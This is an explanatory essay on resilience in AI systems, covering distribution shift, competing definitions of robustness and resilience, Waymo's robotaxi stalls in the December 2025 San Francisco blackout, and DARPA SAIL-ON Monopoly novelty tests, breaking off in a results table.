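# Resilience in learning systems: should AI be designed to adapt to unforeseen circumstances?

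## What robustness, updating and resilience mean for a system that learns

Resilience is the ability of a system to keep its essential functions through a disturbance, or to regain them afterwards. Ecologists made the word a technical term in the 1970s, engineers adopted it, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to systems that learn from data. Designers cannot foresee everything such a system will encounter. A driverless car may reach a junction where the traffic lights have failed, or a hospital's diagnostic software may receive images from a new make of scanner. Designers can build the system to withstand such conditions unchanged, to change in response to them, or to stop and hand over to a person. Arguments about which to prefer easily become confused, because "robust", "adaptive" and "resilient" overlap in ordinary speech and specialists define them in conflicting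 ways.

### Training, release and distribution shift

Most current AI systems contain a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on its input and on many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose the weights by training. They run the network on many examples, compute a loss (a number that grows as the outputs get worse) and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the average loss. When the results are good enough, they release the network. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski, 2025), a paper on AI for mobile phone networks, describes two phases in the life of such a system. It first learns from a stored set of examples, then works on new inputs, typically with no further training. In that case, feedback that arrives after release does not change the weights, and the network is called a frozen model.

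Training examples come from the past, and from the places where someone happened to collect them. Distribution shift is any difference between the data that developers used to build a system and the data that the system meets in use. Write x for an input, y for the right answer, P(x) for how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) for the probability that y is the right answer given x. Then

P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x)

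and either factor can change without the other.

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of two online platforms that carry different mixes of posts, though a given post probably expresses the same sentiment on both. In a concept shift, also known as concept drift, the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) explains that a traffic-signal controller, whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane, can face either shift. Heavier traffic brings counts that never came up in training, which is a covariate shift. In a concept shift, the same counts at one instant come before a very different flow over the next few minutes, so the old signal timing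 is wrong for a familiar input.

Researchers also describe label shift, in which the mix of right answers changes but the inputs typical of each answer stay the same. In a flu epidemic, for example, more patients have flu, but its symptoms are the same as before. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students know, rates concept drift as perhaps the hardest of these changes to adapt to, because it alters P(y | x), which is what a model trained on inputs and right answers tries to estimate. Much of the research has nevertheless focused on covariate shift, according to *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025).

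The distinction is less clear for inputs that never occurred in the old data. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual definition of concept shift doesn't work for these inputs, because there is no old right answer to compare with the new one. The paper therefore has to construct a substitute measure.

Conditions can shift in more ways for a system that acts in the world than for one that only classifies. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists five sources of shift: the starting situation, what the agent observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the world responds, and what earns a reward. Evidence about one source does not carry over to the others, so a robot that copes with odd lighting may still fail on a slippery floor. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a set of tests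 for robots that handle objects, separates changes made before a task begins from changes made during it. A robot can pass the first kind of test through good generalisation alone, while the second kind tests whether it can adapt and recover.

### One input, two right answers

A frozen model can in principle survive a covariate shift. The right answers have not moved, so some single rule is correct for the old inputs and the new ones, and with enough data or a good enough design the developers may find it. Concept shift takes that possibility away. A fixed rule f gives one output f(x) for each input x. Suppose the right answer to x is a before the change and b after it, with a ≠ b. If f(x) = a, the rule is wrong after the change. If f(x) = b, it was wrong before. Any other output is wrong both times. When the answers are numbers, the distances obey

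|f(x) − a| + |f(x) − b| ≥ |a − b|

so at least one of the two errors is half the distance between the answers or more. More training data does not help, since the argument never mentions data.

A fixed rule can give different answers to the same input x under different conditions only if it also receives a further input, s, that signals which condition holds. A rule f(x, s) can return a under the old signal and b under the new one, and be right both times. The signal may be a date, a sensor reading, a warning from an operator or a record of recent outcomes. But somebody has to give the rule a way to receive the signal, and the rule must already respond to it correctly, and neither is assured when nobody foresaw the change.

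Matthiesen and colleagues show how the signal can be lost in practice. A phone network measures only a small part of the state of the world, and its engineers choose measurements that capture normal conditions with little loss of information. A disaster moves the world into states outside the normal range, and because so few measurements describe so many states, normal and disastrous conditions can produce the same readings. The system then receives familiar inputs whose consequences have changed, which is a concept shift.

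Ordinary training does little to prepare for this. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise an average loss,

R(θ) = ∫ L(ω, θ) P(dω)

where ω runs over possible situations, L is the loss in each and P their probability. Matthiesen and colleagues prove that the share of R that comes from a disruptive event shrinks to zero, in proportion, as the probability of the event does. With a probability of one in a million and a loss a thousand times the usual, the event adds a thousandth of the usual loss to the average, and training gains almost nothing by preparing for it. Developers can give rare events extra weight, but only if examples of them are in the data, which means that somebody anticipated them.

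The proof concerns what training rewards and does not limit what a trained network may happen to do well. Matthiesen and colleagues grant that large language models cope with unfamiliar inputs better than statistical theory explains. They still conclude that a resilient network built on statistical learning must keep learning while in use, and they see strong signs that the most extreme events call for techniques beyond machine learning. Learning in use is also risky, because the system must try things to find out what works after a disruption. In their example, a phone network experiments with an unreliable mode of operation and cuts off rescuers at a critical moment.

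### When the truth moves from 20 to 30

Suppose the right answer for the input x = 10 is 20 at first, then becomes 30 when the world changes. After each answer, the system receives a reading of what the answer should have been, which is usually true but can be false. The table gives the size of the error under four rules.

| Rule | Before the change | First answer after it | Second answer | Later answers | Next answer after one false reading of 30 (truth still 20) |
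|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Always 25 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adopt the latest reading | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Change only after two matching readings | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The compromise of 25 is always off by 5. The learner that adopts the latest reading is off by 10 once after the change and then correct. Its total error equals that of the compromise after two answers and is smaller from the third answer on. If the reading was false, however, this learner goes from being right to being off by 10, and it can correct itself at the next step only if it gets more readings.

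Robustness means keeping acceptable performance under changed conditions without changing the system. The rule "always 25" is robust if the task tolerates an error of 5. If the task tolerates only 4, no fixed rule is robust to this change, because any fixed answer is at least 5 away from either 20 or 30. Updating is any change that new data makes to a system's weights or stored information, so the learner's move from 20 to 30 is an update whether the reading was true or false. Adaptation is a change in behaviour that restores or improves performance under new conditions, so the move counts as adaptation only if the world really changed. The learner's internal change is the same in either case, so how often a system updates is no evidence of how well it adapts.

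Whether to act on a reading depends on the probability p that it reflects a real change. After a single reading of 30, the expected error on the next answer is 10(1 − p) for a learner that moves, 10p for one that stays at 20, and 5 for the compromise. Moving is best when p is above one half. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the expected harms are proportional to 100(1 − p), 100p and 25, and the compromise is best when p is between one quarter and three quarters. So hedging is reasonable when a reading is doubtful and large errors are disproportionately bad. But p is hard to estimate for a kind of event with no record.

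The rule that waits for two matching readings ignores a single false one but adds an extra error of 10 after a real change. Waiting longer gives more protection but slows recovery, and an attacker who can send enough matching false readings can get past any fixed waiting time.

### What resilience adds

Besides a good rule for moving from 20 to 30, a resilient system needs a way to notice the change, such as a running comparison of its answers with the outcomes. It also needs a way to limit the damage while the cause is unclear. It could give a range instead of a number, refuse the riskiest tasks or call a person. It must store the old answer of 20 so that it can undo the update if the reading turns out to be false. Its designers also have to decide which functions are essential, such as a car's ability to brake even when it can no longer plan its route.

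*Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023), lists similar requirements: robustness, detection of disturbances, graceful degradation, quick recovery and the ability to improve under disturbance. Graceful degradation means giving core operations priority over lesser services for as long as possible. Improving under disturbance goes further than keeping or regaining functions, and is close to the idea of an "antifragile" system, which gets better through shocks.

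*Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) turns part of this into a mathematical condition and treats resilience as a property of the learning process itself. Let ℓ be the current loss, ℓ₀ the highest acceptable loss and V a non-negative function of the strategies that an attacker and a defender are learning. The process is to satisfy

dV/dt ≤ −α(ℓ − ℓ₀), with α > 0

so V must fall whenever the loss is too high, and learning pulls the system back towards acceptable performance. The condition is only as good as the measurement of ℓ. In the example above, a false reading of 30 makes a correct answer of 20 look like an error of 10, and a system that followed the condition faithfully would make the harmful update.

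### From Holling's forests to Woods's hospitals

The ecologist C. S. Holling introduced the technical sense of "resilience" in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973) to distinguish it from stability. He defined stability as the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster a system returned and the less it fluctuated, the more stable it was. Resilience was the ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships between populations. Holling's main example was the spruce budworm, an insect that periodically devastates the fir trees of eastern Canada. Between outbreaks, fir gains on spruce and birch. During an outbreak, fir dies back and the other trees recover ground. These large swings in population allow the forest community to persist, so it has low stability but high resilience.

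Resilience in this sense also has limits. A small crater lake in Italy kept its character while the land around it passed from steppe to grassland to oak forest. Then, around 171 BC, the Romans built the Via Cassia, which slightly altered the drainage, and the lake's whole ecosystem changed.

Two decades later, Holling (1996) called both properties "resilience" in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*. Engineering resilience is how well a system resists disturbance and how quickly it returns to equilibrium, which is roughly what the 1973 paper meant by stability. Ecological resilience is how much disturbance a system can absorb before other variables and processes control its behaviour. An author who cites Holling for "resilience" may therefore mean either property.

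The two can conflict. On the grasslands of east and south Africa, wild herds grazed in intense bursts, which kept a balance between productive grasses and deep-rooted ones that survive drought. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing. The productive grasses displaced the deep-rooted ones, yields rose, and a drought that the land would once have absorbed could turn it into scrub. Holling concluded that reducing the variability of a living system inevitably reduces its resilience. The evidence comes from managed ecosystems and from the temperature ranges that animals tolerate, so it doesn't establish a law about machines. But it does reveal a possible mistake in testing, which is to treat the speed at which a system recovers from small disturbances as a measure of how large a disturbance it can survive.

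In engineering the meanings multiplied. Woods (2015), an engineer at Ohio State University, sorted the technical literature into four:

- rebound, a return to the earlier state after a shock;
- robustness, for which many authors simply use "resilience" as a synonym;
- graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch when surprises push a system to its limits;
- sustained adaptability, the ability of a network to go on adapting as conditions change over the long run.

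Rebound is close to Holling's engineering resilience. Graceful extensibility has no exact counterpart in Holling, whose ecological measure stops at the point where a system changes character. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, starts from that point. Every system has finite resources, so there is a limit to what it can handle. A brittle system collapses suddenly when events push it past that limit, while one with graceful extensibility brings in new resources and priorities and keeps working in a different way, as an emergency department does after a mass casualty event. The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 pushed a fleet of driverless taxis to such a limit.

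Woods proposes watching for saturation, the point at which current demands have used up a system's room for manoeuvre, and describes three ways a system can collapse. It can run out of responses as problems cascade. Its parts can work at cross-purposes, each achieving its own goal while hindering the others. Or it can keep using outdated approaches as evidence of change builds up, as happens with the rule "always 20". Woods also argues that systems are generally more brittle than the people in charge believe, because staff fill the gaps unnoticed. The evidence for these claims is mostly case studies of people at work, including in hospitals and military history. In those cases, people supplied much of the capacity to stretch. It is unclear whether software can supply it without them, and designers who automate a task may remove that capacity before they know it exists.

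### Where current definitions contradict each other

Recent papers on AI and communications all link resilience to disturbance and continued function, but they agree on little else. For example, they disagree on whether a system that withstands a shock unchanged is resilient. Wang, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems*, say it is, and they treat robustness as one of four capabilities within resilience, along with adaptability, survivability (a return from degraded performance) and recoverability (a return from below the minimum). In their account, an adaptable system differs from a robust one only in that it changes its decisions and settings.

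Bennis, Samarakoon and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems*, set resilience "in sharp contrast" to robustness. They describe robustness as designed in advance against known uncertainties, and resilience as recovery and adaptation in operation. Their paper is not quite consistent, since it also lists inertia, elasticity and plasticity as three interpretations of resilience, and inertia is the capacity to endure a disturbance with hardly any deviation. *Understanding resilience* (2022), from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute that works on safe AI, uses a stricter definition, in which resilience concerns changes where the old behaviour no longer reaches the goal and the system has to adapt. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* likewise defines a resilient system by its ability to adjust its functioning before, during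 or after a disturbance. By Wang and colleagues' definition, the rule "always 25" contributes to resilience wherever an error of 5 is tolerable, but by Fraunhofer IKS's definition it would only be robust.

They also differ on what must survive when something goes wrong. The radio branch of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets standards for mobile networks, asks for systems that continue "operating correctly" during and after a disturbance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accepts degraded operation as long as essential capabilities remain and the system recovers fully in time. *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) bases its definition for AI on NIST's wording. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) similarly asks that critical functions continue and that the loss of performance be limited. Fraunhofer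 IKS lets usefulness vary as long as safety stays constant.

*Resilience*, a 2023 comparison of eleven disciplines by Nisioti, Clark and colleagues, offers the most permissive scheme. It requires only that a system stay above some minimum of fitness, and it sorts systems by whether their structure, their function, both or neither may change. Its labels conflict with those of the engineers. If weights count as structure and correct answers as function, a network that changes its weights to stay correct is "weakly robust" under this scheme. Wang and colleagues would call the same behaviour adaptability, which they define by contrast with robustness.

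Researchers also disagree about whether resilience must involve unforeseen events. Matthiesen and colleagues follow authors who distinguish resilient systems from robust ones by their ability to cope with unanticipated events. *Resilient-Native & Intelligent NextG Systems* (Bennis, 2025) likewise treats resilience as the only option once events lie beyond a system's prior knowledge. Wang and colleagues, however, give as an example of resilience a radio link that resends a lost packet, even though engineers foresaw lost packets and built in the remedy.

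Definitions of resilience differ so much that two papers can both report on it and measure nothing in common. Moskalenko and colleagues found that some AI studies used the word for robustness to deliberately misleading inputs, and others for robustness to injected faults. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines resilience as withstanding, adapting to and recovering from disruptive events, yet one of the measures it lists, the "adaptability delta", is the gain in performance when an agent receives a few worked examples, which involves no disruption. By contrast, *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) scores recovery separately from success.

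Wang and colleagues' broad usage is more workable. It would be odd to deny that a system is resilient because an unforeseen shock failed to disturb it. But Bennis and colleagues are right that making a system robust to a list of stresses shows nothing about how it will handle stresses missing from the list. Resilience is best understood as an outcome in which a system keeps or regains its essential functions, whether by withstanding a shock, adapting or partly shutting down in a safe way. As Wang and colleagues stress, resilience also differs from reliability, and a system can have either without the other. For example, a system that fails often but always recovers is resilient but unreliable.

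### How much can change after release

How a system can respond to a change depends on where it can store new information. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort AI systems on this basis in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026). They write the output as a draw from p(· | z, x), where x is the current input and z is an internal state that holds whatever the system retains from experience. In a frozen system z never changes, so the same question has the same distribution of answers for every user at any date. Above frozen systems, they distinguish three levels of continual learning.

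At the first level, information builds up within a single session, in the context window that holds the conversation so far. If a user tells a chatbot that the answer for x = 10 is now 30, the chatbot can answer 30 for the rest of the conversation and 20 again in a new one. The second level adds an external store, such as a chatbot's memory feature or files an agent writes for itself. A note recording the answer as 30 can then affect every later session, though the weights stay fixed. At the third level, the system's parameters change in response to experience. These are usually the weights, but Pacchiardi and colleagues also include changes to an agent's architecture.

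A chatbot with fixed weights is a frozen model, but Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count it as a frozen system once earlier turns of a conversation influence later answers. This is consistent with the argument about fixed rules, because the conversation serves as the extra input s, so the same weights can be right both before and after the truth changes. This is in-context adaptation, and it works only if the conversation includes the new information and the model uses it properly.

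The levels also differ in how hard a bad update is to reverse. A mistake within a session disappears when the session ends. A false note in stored memory stays until someone finds and deletes it. A change to the weights is harder to isolate, because the same weights contribute to many other answers. The straightforward remedy is to restore an earlier copy of the weights, but this also discards anything useful the system has learned since. How far a mistake spreads depends on whether the stored memory or changed weights belong to one user or to a central system, where one false reading can make answers worse for everyone.

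Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off retraining by a user and new versions from the developer, since neither is continuous or automatic. Fraunhofer IKS would count such changes, and accepts adaptation by the system itself or by engineers who keep revising it. They differ in where they draw the boundary of the system. A frozen model cannot learn that 20 has become 30, but a company that monitors the model, notices the errors and ships a corrected version can, as fast as its staff and release schedule allow.

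If a system keeps learning after release, a test at launch covers only its starting state. Two copies that are identical at release can diverge as they interact with different users, and each copy's answers influence what its users ask next. Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers should ideally retest a system after every step of adaptation, but consider this infeasible for systems that change often and separately for each user.

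## Driverless taxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and other American cities. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Fortune reported. That was nearly a third of the city. Traffic lights went dark, and officials advised residents to stay at home. Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark traffic lights and given the cars a rule for them, but stalled cars still held up public transport, firefighters and an ambulance. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

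### Noon to midnight

Under the rule, a car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and then takes a turn. Sometimes the car also sends a request to a remote agent, an employee who checks that it is safe to go, and waits at the junction for a reply. Waymo reported in a blog post three days later, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

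Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for some hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, the number of requests from the cars rose far above normal. Replies slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended rides and began parking its cars or calling them back to depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

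Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, put the retrievals at at least 63 in its summary of a later hearing. It also reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, apparently confusing stops with cars. Waymo said some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

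According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it. A stalled car later delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. This is probably an undercount, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports. The agency also concedes that it is hard to separate the harm the cars did from the harm the outage did.

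### How the queue grows

A small staff can support a large fleet as long as the cars get into difficulty at different times. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) lists about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, as of February 2026. One agent for every 43 cars is ample if each car rarely needs advice and the requests are unrelated. In a blackout, however, hundreds of cars meet the same uncertain situation in the same hour, so their requests come together. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal this problem.

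Nobody outside the company can reconstruct the real queue. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven driverless-vehicle companies questioned refused to say how often their cars need human help. The numbers below are therefore invented, only to illustrate the mechanism.

Suppose 800 cars are on the road and the agents can answer 10 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends a request every 160 minutes on average, so 5 arrive per minute and the agents are idle half the time. In the blackout each moving car sends one every 40 minutes, so 20 arrive per minute. A waiting car sends no further requests. If Q is the number of cars waiting, then

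dQ/dt = (800 − Q)/40 − 10

and, starting from an empty queue, Q = 400(1 − e^(−t/40)) after t minutes.

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that joins now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 90 | 9 minutes |
| 30 | about 210 | 21 minutes |
| 60 | about 310 | 31 minutes |
| Long run | 400 | 40 minutes |

The queue levels off only because half the fleet has stopped. Yet each car still drives for an average of 40 minutes between requests, which would seem acceptable in a test of a single vehicle. If managers suspend the service after 55 minutes, about 300 cars will already be waiting, and the agents will need another half hour to clear them even if no new requests come in. In practice, more would come in because cars heading to a depot still have to cross dark junctions. San Francisco received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension, as one would expect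 from such a backlog.

The model leaves out how stopped cars obstruct one another. Smith, a legal scholar, noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who responds to the second car in a line cannot get it moving until someone releases the first. Smith suspected that this is hard to manage if a company treats each vehicle as independent instead of as part of a larger system, and that sorting requests poorly can make delays spiral beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. He was openly speculating, before Waymo had explained what happened, but the company's later explanation is compatible with his account.

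### Who ran out of capacity

Waymo had designed its service to handle scattered dark signals. Beyond that limit, the service needed what Woods calls graceful extensibility, the ability to keep adapting past the conditions a system was designed for. But the cars could adapt only by asking a person for help, and the number of people was limited. The company would have needed to bring in more agents, deal first with the cars that were blocking others, or take cars off the road before the queue formed. These are mostly decisions for managers, and a better driving program would not have made them.

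The hotline for first responders became overloaded, much as the agents' queue did, and people outside the company then made up the shortfall. Firefighters moved cars by hand, and Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo's chief executive to get the vehicles off the streets. Smith says first responders in cities such as San Francisco are in effect subsidising automated driving.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. He said Waymo could not deal with so many robotaxis needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have problems. Waymo's account of how the failure happened is almost the same as his, but they disagree about whether the company should have been ready. Waymo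 called the evening a "novel challenge", a description that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, rejected in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), saying that "California loses power all the time."

The evidence mostly supports the critics. Waymo had written a rule for dark signals, so it expected power cuts, and it said that its confirmation checks had worked in smaller ones. It also said that the checks dated from its early deployment and that it was only now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. There had also been a warning about the hotline. According to SFMTA, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls during an emergency on 8 June 2025 without getting an effective response.

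Koopman's criticism of Waymo's timing is easier to make in hindsight. Waymo could not have predicted from one car getting in the way of a fire crew at 2:20 pm that its agents would be overwhelmed at 5. But by about 3 pm it was recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power, so its managers had reason to prepare for a long outage almost three hours before they suspended the service.

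### When a stopped car becomes the hazard

Stopping is the usual fallback for a machine that is unsure what to do, and for a single car it is often right. Let r be the extra harm to expect if the car crosses without confirmation, h the harm it does per minute by standing in the junction, and w the wait in minutes. Waiting is the better choice as long as

h · w < r

On a normal day w is small, but in the invented example above it passes half an hour. The harm per minute also rises, because each additional stopped car leaves less room for an ambulance to get around. So a rule that is correct for a one-minute wait can be badly wrong for a thirty-minute one, even though the junction is the same. A car cannot take this into account unless it receives information about the queue.

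It also matters where the car stops, because h is close to zero at the kerb. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that an automated vehicle should reach when it can't finish its trip, and Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard on driving automation, SAE J3016, should set a minimum requirement for what qualifies. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, which a human driver would not do, arguably belongs at level 3 of that standard, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the system provides its own fallback.

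Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles often pull over if they lose timely contact with remote staff. Some of Waymo's cars evidently did not pull over while they waited for remote staff. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued in CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* that the cars could have pulled over by themselves, and that regulators created the problem by requiring a constant connection. His argument for giving the cars more independence has some force, but it assumes that they lost their mobile signal, which outside experts also suspected at first. Waymo, which has the logs, blames the number of requests the cars sent to remote staff.

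Human confirmation isn't always safe either. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

### The engineers' repair

Waymo began updating its whole fleet within days. By the end of January 2026, it could mark a region as blacked out so that cars there would send fewer requests about dark signals, and it had set up an internal alert for sudden jumps in these requests. It later told city supervisors that it had also introduced a system for deciding which problems to handle first and had given its hotline staff more training.

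The blackout marker serves as the extra input s that a fixed rule needs, because a dark signal may justify a check with an agent on a normal day and a plain four-way stop in a blackout. In the invented example, if the marker cut each car's requests to one every 100 minutes, the agents would receive 8 requests per minute. They could answer them all, so no lasting backlog would form.

Whether the system adapted depends on where one draws its boundary. Engineers, not the cars, worked out that the blackout had made the cars' requests counterproductive, and then changed the software. That is adaptation under Fraunhofer IKS's broad boundary, but not continual learning under Pacchiardi and colleagues' narrower one. The broader boundary suits a taxi service better, because cars, agents and engineers provide it together. But it also means judging the service by how fast its people respond, and they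 changed the software only after the emergency. The only useful change of behaviour that night, the suspension, was a management decision.

The repair is also narrow, because the marker and the alert both concern dark traffic signals. They make the fleet more robust to a disturbance that Waymo now anticipates. Better sorting of problems and a better-staffed hotline would help in any kind of emergency, but outsiders are least able to check those improvements. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when it would have more capacity.

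### Regulators, fireworks and floods in 2026

Regulators struggled even to get the facts. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company's representative cited trade secrets when the California commission asked how many cars had stalled. Waymo released the figures three weeks later. San Francisco then asked the commission to require emergency plans scaled to fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. Koopman went further in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), saying regulators should demand some proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

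Other authorities moved in the same direction. Texas adopted rules that require emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) reports that in July the federal road safety regulator warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders and said it would speed up work on the first national performance standards. The article also cites an insurance institute's finding that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. This is strong evidence about ordinary driving, but crash statistics do not cover incidents in which a car blocks an ambulance without a collision.

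No later blackout on the scale of December's appears to have tested the repair, but other kinds of emergency stranded cars. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that on 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of Waymo cars in the Presidio, a San Francisco park, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. On 18 November, cars stalled on flooded streets and again blocked intersections. Waymo suspended service at about 11 am that day, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026).

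The floods show how hard it is to set the threshold for stopping. In May, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because some had driven onto flooded roads in Texas, and it tightened their weather limits. In November, cars stood still in the water or in front of it. It isn't known whether the tighter limits contributed, but a change that keeps cars from driving into floodwater can easily make them stop in the road more often.

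Waymo's managers did become quicker to withdraw the cars. In December 2025 the company suspended service about six hours after the first signals failed. On 23 November 2026, with larger storms forecast, it suspended its Bay Area service at 4 am, after several days of talks with the mayor. *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the company's statement: "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads." The November suspension is the best evidence from 2026 that the company, as distinct from its cars, had adapted. But an earthquake would come without a forecast, when the cars were already on the streets and possibly out of contact. Withdrawal also keeps the roads clear by leaving people without rides, which is a small loss while other transport is available. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley have called for emergency plans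 that also cover a city where large numbers of people depend on automated vehicles.

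## Game-playing agents tested on rules they have not seen

Researchers cannot rerun the San Francisco blackout with a different fleet, but in a game they can change one rule at a chosen moment, keep everything else the same and repeat the test hundreds of times. They can also hide the change from the people who built the agent, which is about as close as a laboratory can get to an event the designers did not foresee.

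### A secret rule change in Monopoly

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded tests of this kind from 2019 to 2023 in a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). Novelty means a change in the environment that a system's designers did not prepare it for. In chess, for example, the board might gain extra columns, or captured pieces might return after a delay. Holder, Langley and colleagues explain in *Introduction to open-world AI* (2025) that in earlier research the same people had often built both the agent (the program that chooses the actions) and its test, so the changes were not truly unanticipated. SAIL-ON put a firewall between the ten teams that designed agents and the six that evaluated them. It also required each agent to work in several domains, which discouraged teams from tuning an agent to one game.

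One of the games was Monopoly. A trial consisted of 100 games against three standard opponents programmed by the evaluators. At some point the evaluators changed a rule, such as the rent for a hotel, the order of the squares or the number of properties in a colour set, and kept the change for the rest of the trial. They did not tell the designers which changes they might use.

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, describe the agent that did best on most measures. They decided against training a large neural network in advance, because they did not know what to train it for. Instead, their agent simulates each possible move one step ahead, discards moves that risk bankruptcy, and scores the resulting positions with a formula:

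V = assets + short-term rent + long-term rent + monopoly value

The first term is the value of the agent's unmortgaged property. The two rent terms estimate the rent the agent will collect minus the rent it will owe, one over the next five turns and the other over five circuits of the board. The last term is the potential income from completing and developing a colour set.

The agent can adapt because rents, set sizes and dice probabilities are adjustable values in this formula. It stores the expected values and compares them with what happens. It can read some values from the state of the game, but it discovers others only by acting, for example by selling a property and checking how much it receives. When a value differs from the stored one, the agent puts the new value into the formula and uses it for later decisions.

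A loaded die is harder to recognise, because a run of sixes may be luck. The agent therefore combines a prior belief about the die with the rolls it has seen. If aᵢ expresses the prior belief in face i, nᵢ is the number of times that face has come up and K is the number of faces, the most probable value for the chance of face i is

pᵢ = (aᵢ + nᵢ − 1) / (Σ(aⱼ + nⱼ) − K)

As an invented example, suppose aᵢ = 11 for each of six faces, which is equivalent to having already seen every face ten times. After 60 rolls with 30 sixes, the estimated chance of a six is 40/120, or one third, even though half the rolls were sixes. With aᵢ = 2, the estimate would be 31/66, or 47%. A weaker prior lets the estimate adjust faster to a real change, but also makes it more sensitive to luck. The learner deciding whether 20 had really become 30 faced the same trade-off.

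### Winning without noticing

The evaluators sorted their changes to the game into three groups. Attribute changes alter a number such as a rent or a mortgage rate. Representation changes move properties around the board or between colour sets. Class changes introduce new kinds of property or action. The evaluators counted a detection as correct only if the agent reported the change after it happened and had raised no false alarm before it.

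| Change | Trials with a correct detection | Games won | Games won by the best rival team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 75% | 58% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 78% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 71% | 58% |
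| Class, medium | 47% | 65% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |

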